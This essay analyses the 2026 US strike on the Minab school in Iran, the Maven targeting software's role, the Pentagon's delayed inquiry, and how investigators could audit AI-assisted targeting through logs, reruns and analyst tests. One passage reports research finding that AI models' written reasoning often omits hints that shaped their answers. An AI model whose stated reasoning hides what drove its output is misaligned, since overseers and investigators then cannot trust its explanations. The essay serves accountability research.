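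Counts of the dead range from 156 to about 180. The lowest and most detailed count comes from the prosecutor in Minab and appears in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026): 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. On 11 March, OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported 165 or more deaths. Iranian officials told the BBC that 168 people had died, including around 110 children, according to The Jerusalem Post. By May they were saying more than 175, according to Stewart and Zengerle (2026) of Reuters, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported about 180.

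The prosecutor's figure seems the best available, because it is a final count and breaks the dead down by category. He is an official of a government at war with the United States, but his total is lower than the one his own side had been using, so it is unlikely to be propaganda. He counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the pupils, although most news reports describe a girls' school.

### How the school stayed on the target list

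The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. According to Air Force Times, Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images shows that a wall appeared between them sometime between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website and posted on social media. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer dates the school's separate entrances to 2015 or early 2016 and identifies an outdoor play area visible on Google Earth from 2017.

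According to the military's preliminary finding, Central Command took its coordinates from a record at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency that still classed the building as part of the base. The New York Times (2026) published the finding on 11 March, eleven days after the strike.

According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder, an analyst flagged the changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because the systems involved did not exchange data. Tim Kaine, a Democratic senator, complained to Hegseth that the military had kept revalidating the school as a target anyway. In his letter, Kaine (2026) asked what procedure exists for an analyst who doubts a target, and what then happens to the target.

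Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets had repeatedly issued warnings that the intelligence was out of date and needed checking. These warnings gave the military a second chance to catch the error. Senior officers bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), and the sources thought that this had contributed directly to the strike. If they are right, the military cannot say that it had no way of knowing the intelligence was out of date. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and comparing a new satellite image with an old one is feasible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had already concluded from the outdated data alone that the United States failed to take all feasible precautions.

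Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, gave a different impression in May, when he told Congress that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. The base may well have been a lawful target, but a wall had separated the school from it for about a decade. An attack on the base would therefore explain the school's destruction only if the missiles had missed, and the preliminary finding was that they hit the location given in the record.

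### What Maven did

Central Command ran the opening attacks on Iran with the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a Pentagon project begun in 2017. Google worked on the project until its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Maven brings intelligence from many sources into one program, where staff can plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior officials said Maven identified the most important targets and helped match weapons to them. Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) notes that Central Command also used Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, through Maven. According to The Decoder, it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

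American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in those 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That average doesn't show how long people spent on each target, since many worked in parallel and, as Kaine's letter mentions, planners had preselected lists.

Officials mostly blame people for the strike on the school in Minab. Those who spoke to The New York Times thought new technology was an unlikely cause and the strike was an ordinary wartime mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports the same view from its sources, and points out that reviewers who never compared new images with old ones had little reason to doubt the record. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups Minab with the strikes on a hospital in Kunduz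 in 2015 and a car in Kabul in 2021. The timing supports this reading, since the record had been wrong for about ten years and an officer working from a paper list would have found the same building on it.

Others ask whether the software passed on the old data and made it look current. More than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon on 12 March to ask whether Maven had identified the school as a target, and Central Command declined to comment to The Washington Post on its use of AI. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that a design flaw can have outsized effects when software does so much to turn intelligence into recommendations, and that operators have very little time to review those recommendations. A Ukrainian drone developer interviewed by Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, called the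 danger familiar in semi-autonomous warfare.

According to Bloomberg's account of the unpublished investigation, which Crust News summarised, the investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery and too much reliance on AI. Too much reliance on AI is compatible with the report that officers ignored warnings built into their own platform, even though ignoring warnings looks like too little reliance on software. An officer who assumes that the system has already screened a list of targets may feel safe dismissing an alert about one of them.

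Speed matters even if software adds no errors. Suppose one record in a thousand is badly out of date. A staff that works through 50 targets a week will meet such a record about once in five months and may catch it, while a staff that works through 1,000 in a day will meet about one that day. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI which merely copies existing tasks can speed up this kind of error. He thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

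### The inquiry, month by month

Within a week of the strike, military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible, according to Reuters' *US investigation points to likely US responsibility in Iran school strike* (2026). President Trump said in March that, in his opinion, Iran had done it, although video showed a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. By 11 March the preliminary finding had leaked and the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation, intending to interview everyone from the planners to the people who fired. Accounts of the investigation mention interviews with service members but none with survivors.

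The Pentagon then gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command but has not named him. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, members of Congress say he submitted a first version of his report in April, and Central Command has kept it since. On 19 May, Cooper said the inquiry was nearly finished.

In June Trump told reporters that "mistakes are made" in war and that the report might come out as early as the next day. Reader Supported News' *Pentagon* reported that the military might instead classify it. The same month, senators added a clause to their draft defence bill that would restrict three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until he handed over details of the strike, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls’ School Strike* (2026). This step was unusual and suggests that Congress has few ways to make a secretary produce a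 document.

*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes further demands from lawmakers in July. Kaine's letter, with its deadline of 14 August, came the same month, as did a CNN report about a separate review that the intelligence agencies normally carry out after such a failure. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describes the review as delayed, while Crust News understood that nobody had ordered it. An official told CNN that Central Command had "locked down the investigation".

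Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported on 15 October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the congressional elections of 3 November at the earliest, though it had been nearly finished for months. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) quoted an analyst who assumed that the administration did not want to remind voters of the dead children. Five days after Bloomberg's story, when a reporter asked Hegseth what he had to say to the families, he said that the investigation was still going on and that the Pentagon would release it when the time came (Rupar 2026; RIA Novosti, *Хегсет*, 2026). His answer does not quite contradict Bloomberg's story, because a finished report can still be under review.

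On 26 November, after the elections and 271 days after the strike, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released the findings. It had admitted the Kabul strike after 19 days. It also classified the Kabul investigation but published a summary about two months after the strike, so secrecy alone does not explain why the Minab findings remain unpublished. The Pentagon may have better reasons for waiting, since the war is still going on and the full file presumably describes how the United States chooses targets in Iran. Neither reason would prevent it from publishing a one-page account of who fired and why.

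Appointing an outside general met the usual demand for an independent investigator, but it made little difference to what the public learned, because the command he was investigating could withhold his report. Kaine asked who else had to approve the report and what criteria they were using, which may matter more than who wrote it.

The UN mission investigating Iran concluded in September that there were "reasonable grounds" for regarding the Minab strike as an American war crime. It described the school as clearly identifiable and the failure to update the database as worse than negligence. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than proof in a criminal trial, and the mission had no access to the American files, so it could not know whether an officer saw the warnings or how he interpreted them. Those facts could determine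 whether the attack was reckless or only careless. The Pentagon has the files but has published no findings, so the mission's are the only official ones in public.

The finding is unlikely to lead to a case at the International Criminal Court. Neither Iran nor the United States is a member, so the court has no jurisdiction unless Iran accepts it by a special declaration. Iran is unlikely to make one, because it would also expose Iranian officials to prosecution. The American investigation therefore does not carry even the faint threat of a foreign trial that an Israeli one does.

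### One investigation, 13,629 munitions

In May, after American forces had used 13,629 munitions against Iran, Cooper knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties, presumably the one into Minab.

Earlier wars make it very unlikely that only one strike in the campaign harmed civilians badly enough to need investigating. The 2025 campaign in Yemen, with more than 1,000 targets, produced 18 incidents that the Pentagon had accepted or was still assessing by the following February. At the same rate, the 13,000 or so targets hit in the first month in Iran would produce about 234 incidents to examine. The comparison is rough because the Iran target count may include Israeli strikes, the Yemen incident count had nine months to grow, and Cooper may have meant only full command investigations, not first-level assessments. Even at a tenth of the Yemen rate, there would be more than 20 incidents.

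A likelier explanation is that few people were looking. Central Command had one person left on its civilian harm team, and most reports of harm in Yemen had come from NGOs, which find it harder to work in Iran. The Minab strike drew an investigation because more than 100 children died at once, on video, beside a well-known base. A family killed in an apartment in another city is much easier to miss. Software can multiply the number of strikes a staff plans in a day, but the number of people who check afterwards has not grown comparably.

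### The families

By late November there was no public sign that the United States had offered any Minab family a payment or an apology. Ex gratia payments for the 156 dead would total $780,000 at $5,000 each, or $2.34 million at $15,000 each, both within the yearly limit of $3 million. But the Pentagon has a rule against paying populations at war with the United States, and its lawyers could apply it to every Iranian. The families are also unlikely to get redress under the Foreign Claims Act or from an American court.

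The United States has paid Iranian families before. In July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacking fighter, killing all 290 people on board. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice the following year. In 1996 the United States settled for $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the families of the 248 Iranians killed. It paid $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others, without admitting liability. At the lower rate, payments for the 120 pupils killed at Minab would total $18 million, six times what the Pentagon may spend on ex gratia payments in a year.

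The settlement took nearly eight years and came about because two treaties gave Iran a plausible way to bring the case. One protected civil aircraft, so it would not cover a strike on a school. The other was a 1955 treaty of friendship between the two countries, which the United States ended in 2019.

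## What AI changes about proving what went wrong

Navy investigators could work out why the *Vincennes* fired because the ship's combat system had recorded its tracking data. Several of the crew had reported that the airliner was descending towards them, but the tapes showed it climbing. The system had tracked it correctly and the crew had misread the data, partly because the large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

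Modern targeting software is harder to examine afterwards. Its recommendations may depend on thousands of records and on patterns nobody wrote down, and it can pick the wrong house even when it works as its makers intended.

### An invented strike

In an invented example, an eight-year-old intelligence record lists a house as an armed group's radio station. The group left six years ago and a family bought the house, but nobody corrected the record. One morning a drone photographs several men carrying boxes from a van to the door. They are relatives delivering furniture. A targeting program merges the record and the photographs into one entry, scores it 87 out of 100 and ranks it third on a list of 60 possible targets. The screen shows the score and that morning's date, but shows the date of the old record only after a click. The commander has told his staff to approve anything above 80 that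 looks right and to finish the list by noon. An analyst approves the house after nine seconds, and a missile kills a family of six.

There are six obvious explanations, and several may be true at once. The data may have been out of date, or the model may have given too much weight to a van and some boxes. The interface may have hidden the record's age, or the analyst may have failed to click to see it. The commander may have set the threshold too low and the deadline too short. The supplier may have released an update the week before that changed how the program merges records, and told nobody. Mahanty (2024), in slides on AI and civilian harm, adds a seventh possibility, that an enemy planted false data.

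### The evidence and what it separates

| Evidence | What it would show | Causes it helps to separate |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and its change history | Whether an update altered the result, and who approved the update | Supplier and commander |
| Input data | Whether the score depended on the old record, and whether the program had its date | Data and model |
| Score and threshold | How often houses with that score turn out to be homes, and who knew | Model and commander |
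| What the screen showed | Whether the analyst could see the record's age | Interface and analyst |
| Time spent on this house and on others | Whether nine seconds was one person's habit or everybody's pace | Analyst and commander |
| Alternatives rejected | Whether the program had considered "family home", and whether the analyst ever refused a target | Model, interface and analyst |

The input data is most useful if the investigator can run the program again. Suppose the same version scores the house 87 on the original data, 35 without the old record and 62 without the photographs. Both lower scores are below the commander's threshold of 80, so the strike depended on both the record and the photographs, and deleting the record would have saved the family. Another run can show whether the data or the model was at fault. The data was at fault if the program received the record without a date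 and the score drops to 50 once the investigator adds one, but the model was at fault if the program had the date and ignored it.

In an Air Force test described in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, AI-written strike plans did not account for factors such as the weather. An officer gave the example of using an infrared weapon in cloudy conditions. A log of the inputs would show whether such a program received the forecast but did not use it, or never received it.

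Rerunning a case may not reproduce the original result. If the supplier has since replaced the model, the investigator is testing a different program. Some models also choose their output partly at random, so the investigator may have to run the case a hundred times and report how often the house scores above 80. Several models may also have contributed to the result. According to Semafor, Maven draws on language models that scan and summarise documents. If one of them summarised the old record as "radio station" and dropped the date, the investigator needs that summary too.

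A score of 87 out of 100 does not necessarily mean an 87 per cent chance that the target is real. Suppose a town has 5,000 houses and an armed group uses 100 of them. A program that flags 90 of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 4,900 will list 90 military houses and 98 homes. Its supplier could truthfully advertise that it is right about 98 per cent of homes, even though just over half the houses on its list are homes. Performance also varies with conditions. In 2024 Maven's algorithms reportedly recognised a tank about 60 per cent of the time in good weather and 30 per cent in snow, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York. Those figures are old, and an investigator would need current ones for houses in that town and season.

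### Why the analyst agreed

To find out whether the screen or the analyst was at fault, the investigator could mix the saved screen in with ordinary cases and show them to 20 other analysts without telling them what happened. If 17 approve the house as a target, the screen is probably at fault, and disciplining the original analyst will not prevent another such strike. This test also avoids the hindsight that affected the reviews of the Uruzgan video.

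The 17 approvals might reflect automation bias, or just a screen that left out the one fact the approvers needed. To help tell which, a second group should see the screen with the record's age on it. Warnings about over-trust are common, such as one quoted by Medill on the Hill (2026), a student news service, but measurements are rarer. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from people or from AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the over-trust levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public with no commander waiting for their answer, so the result is only suggestive for trained analysts.

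A military could test directly whether its analysts are checking the targets on the list. Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to check that staff are paying attention, and a targeting program could likewise insert houses already known to be ordinary homes. Records of analysts' decisions would help too. If one in 20 houses on the list is really an ordinary home, an analyst who has approved his last 400 has probably stopped checking, because he should have seen about 20 such homes.

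Asking the program for its reasons is less reliable than rerunning it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested models on questions containing hints to the answers and examined the cases where a hint had influenced the answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but an investigator should treat a model's explanation as evidence to be checked against the logs.

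### The same strike under three rules

If a crime requires intent, prosecutors have to show that somebody meant to attack civilians. The statute of the International Criminal Court excuses a mistake of fact if it means the person lacked the required intent. The analyst believed the house was a radio station, so his mistake ends the case against him, however careless he was. The software strengthens his defence, because its score of 87 is a written reason for his belief, dated that morning.

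The mistake may not protect everyone. Marta Bo, a researcher interviewed in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), accepts that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. In the invented case, her argument works best against the commander, and only if he knew about errors in the list. If he had read in a test report that many houses on the list were homes and still kept the noon deadline, a prosecutor could say he consciously accepted the risk. He would answer that every commander knows some of his intelligence is wrong. Courts and scholars also disagree about whether recklessness is enough for this crime.

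The test for negligence is what a reasonable person would have done, so an honest mistake is a defence only if it was also reasonable. Even if only one house in 20 on the list were a home, a five-minute check that caught half of these errors would have a one-in-40 chance of saving a family of six. On average, that would save one life for every 33 minutes of checking. A commander who skipped such checks would need a good reason, such as rockets about to be launched on orders from that radio station.

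The defence can still succeed, because each person can point to another. The analyst followed instructions, and the commander relied on the supplier's 98 per cent. The supplier assumed that the records were current, and the clerk responsible for them was working through a backlog. If each explanation is reasonable, a court looking for one careless person will find nobody. A court can avoid this by judging the state's conduct as a whole, as the Dutch judges did over Chora, and by holding missing records against the state. It could also follow Bo, who treats relying on outdated records as a preventable failure to configure the system properly, because targeting platforms let planners choose which datasets to use and can flag old data. The military would be responsible for that failure even if no operator did anything unusual. In the United States, sovereign immunity would stop the family from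 suing over it, and the supplier might plead a contractor's defence.

Under no-fault compensation, the family would not need to prove a mistake. They would have to show that the state's missile hit the house and that the dead were civilians, which requires a flight log and testimony from neighbours, not the model's settings. The software would matter only if officials cited the score as proof that the men with the boxes were fighters.

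If a state pays compensation without proof of fault, nobody has to explain what went wrong. A family might be paid while the outdated record that contributed to the harm stays in the database. Civil aviation separates investigation from compensation. Crash investigators look for causes in order to prevent a repeat, and airlines owe compensation up to a fixed limit whether or not they were negligent. A state could do the same, and its analysts might speak more openly if their answers did not determine who paid.

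### What the American military has to record

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Designers must choose technology and data that "relevant personnel" can understand, audit and explain. The Pentagon's director of testing must set standards for collecting data once a weapon is in service, but this data is mainly for checking that weapons stay reliable as their software or surroundings change. The directive does not expressly require a log of each strike, and "relevant personnel" need not include an outside investigator.

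The directive may not cover the invented program, because it applies only to weapon systems. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that point out potential targets to an operator or rank the targets he has selected, so it could cover software built into a drone's controls. It arguably does not cover the same software on a planner's desktop. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating targeting software as a weapon system itself, which would need a new definition. The directive also does not cover the CIA, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out.

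Even where the directive applies, its definition of failure might not cover this kind of error. It defines failure as a system's inability to perform as intended or designed, and lists human error, coding errors and enemy deception among the causes. If the designers intended the program to merge old records with new images, and it did, they can say it has not failed.

President Trump ordered an update of the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June. The Pentagon had 90 days, until 3 September, so some of this wording may have changed. The memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster, but it also requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. That should leave a record of which version was running, which would help investigators. The memorandum's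 definition of "AI incident response" covers degraded performance and lost data, but not harm to people.

A Senate draft of the 2027 defence act, which the Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June, would go further. It would require systems to keep records of target selection data and logic, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the draft became law in that form, the investigator could expect the input data and perhaps the score, but there might still be no record of what the screen showed or how long the analyst looked at it. The draft would also have the Pentagon's testing office check such systems, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

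Lack of storage space is not a good reason to go without logs. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that Maven's use during the Iran campaign peaked at about 20 billion tokens a day (tokens are the short pieces of text a language model reads and writes). At roughly four characters each, that is about 80 gigabytes for the peak day, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Imagery takes far more space, but the military already archives much of it, and a log could record only which image the program used.

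### The supplier's secrets

An investigator may need help from the company that made an AI system to rerun an old version of it. The company has commercial reasons to keep its training data and test results private, and legal reasons not to help prove its product defective. Neither the 2023 directive nor Trump's memorandum obliges it to show them to an investigator, so access depends heavily on the contract.

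American law generally protects such secrets. The Freedom of Information Act, which made many of the military's investigations public, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The military could therefore release its own part of a file and still withhold the part about the software. Courts have reached different conclusions in civilian cases. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld a prison sentence although the maker of a program that rated the defendant's risk of reoffending would not reveal how it calculated the score. A year later a federal judge let Houston teachers pursue a claim that their school district had denied them due process by judging them on a private company's secret scores.

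The military may also have little desire to investigate the AI's role. A Pentagon official told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that responsibility for using any AI tool lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself" (NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That rule is sensible for deciding who answers for a strike but risky as a guide to investigation, because an officer who takes it literally can examine only the analyst's conduct and never ask for the model.

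### More strikes, the same investigators

Suppose a command has ten investigators who can each complete ten assessments a year. If it carries out 1,000 strikes and one in ten produces a credible report of civilian harm, the investigators can examine all 100 reports. If software then raises the number of strikes to 5,000 and halves the rate of harm, there will be 250 reports, and the team can examine 40 per cent of them. With one investigator, the number Central Command has, the share falls to 4 per cent. Better software can therefore make each strike safer while more civilians are harmed and investigators examine a smaller share of their cases.

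International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports on a legal statement by the Pentagon's chief AI officer about the use of Grok, xAI's language model. The strikes took place over 96 hours, an average of about one every three minutes. These figures don't show how many of the strikes would have happened without software. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents of civilian harm in Iran, according to The Intercept, but in May the head of Central Command knew of one active investigation.

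The Pentagon has considered dropping case-by-case work in large wars. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) summarises a study that the Center commissioned from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the government. According to the summary, major combat may require estimates for a whole campaign instead of an assessment of each incident. Such estimates are reasonable if thousands of cases would otherwise get no attention. A commander would benefit from learning that his program mistakes homes for radio stations, but the family in the invented strike would never learn why their house was on the list.

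Random checks would make a small team of investigators more useful. If they examined 100 of the 5,000 strikes at random, whether or not anyone had complained, and found that eight had hit the wrong target, the true error rate would probably lie between about 4 and 15 per cent. They would also find some families whose cases nobody had reported. A random sample of reported cases would miss those families.

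### Better records and quicker reviews

Software may still improve investigations. The strike logs from the war against the Islamic State were often unreliable, but a targeting program can record every input, screen and click as it happens. The military could also make such a log hard to falsify, using a simpler method than the blockchain audit trails Bo mentions. Each entry would carry a short digital fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry would invalidate every later fingerprint. The military could lodge the latest fingerprint with a court or an inspector general each day without revealing secrets. This would prove that nobody had altered the log afterwards, though not that the log was complete.

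Supporters also expect AI to prevent some of the harm. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, from CNA, a research organisation that advises the US military, argues that states have neglected their duty to take all feasible precautions and should ask how AI can help them meet it. Lauren Spink of CIVIC thinks AI could help militaries "improve their track record on civilian casualties" while humans remain accountable, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. Semafor goes further and says that software comparing satellite images or searching the internet would probably have noticed the school at Minab. In the invented strike, a program that flagged any record over five years old for a fresh check would have saved the family.

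The 97 per cent reduction in assessment time is weaker evidence, because the Army exercise behind it, Scarlet Dragon, did not test whether the AI assistant could establish who died in a strike. According to the Department of War's report, civil affairs staff in the exercise used the assistant to validate information about the civilian environment, such as where people live and what they depend on. Staff use such information mostly to plan operations. The Intercept wrote that the assistant had cut the time needed "to produce civilian assessments", which sounds as if it means reviews of casualties.

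An equally fast tool for casualty reviews would help less than the figure suggests. If searching records takes 30 per cent of the time an assessment needs, cutting search time by 97 per cent shortens the assessment by 29 per cent. The ten investigators could then complete 141 of the 250 reports instead of 100, but 109 families would still be waiting. A tool that reads the same databases as the targeting program may also repeat its mistakes. In the invented case, it would find the old record, match it to the strike and report that the strike killed a radio crew.

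The rest of the work mostly involves dealing with people. In November 2024 Central Command presented a case study of its first interview under the new civilian harm rules with someone injured or bereaved by an American operation. The Center of Excellence had helped assess whether the person was a civilian, advised on how to question a trauma survivor, and put the command in touch with NGOs. The center has since lost most of its staff.
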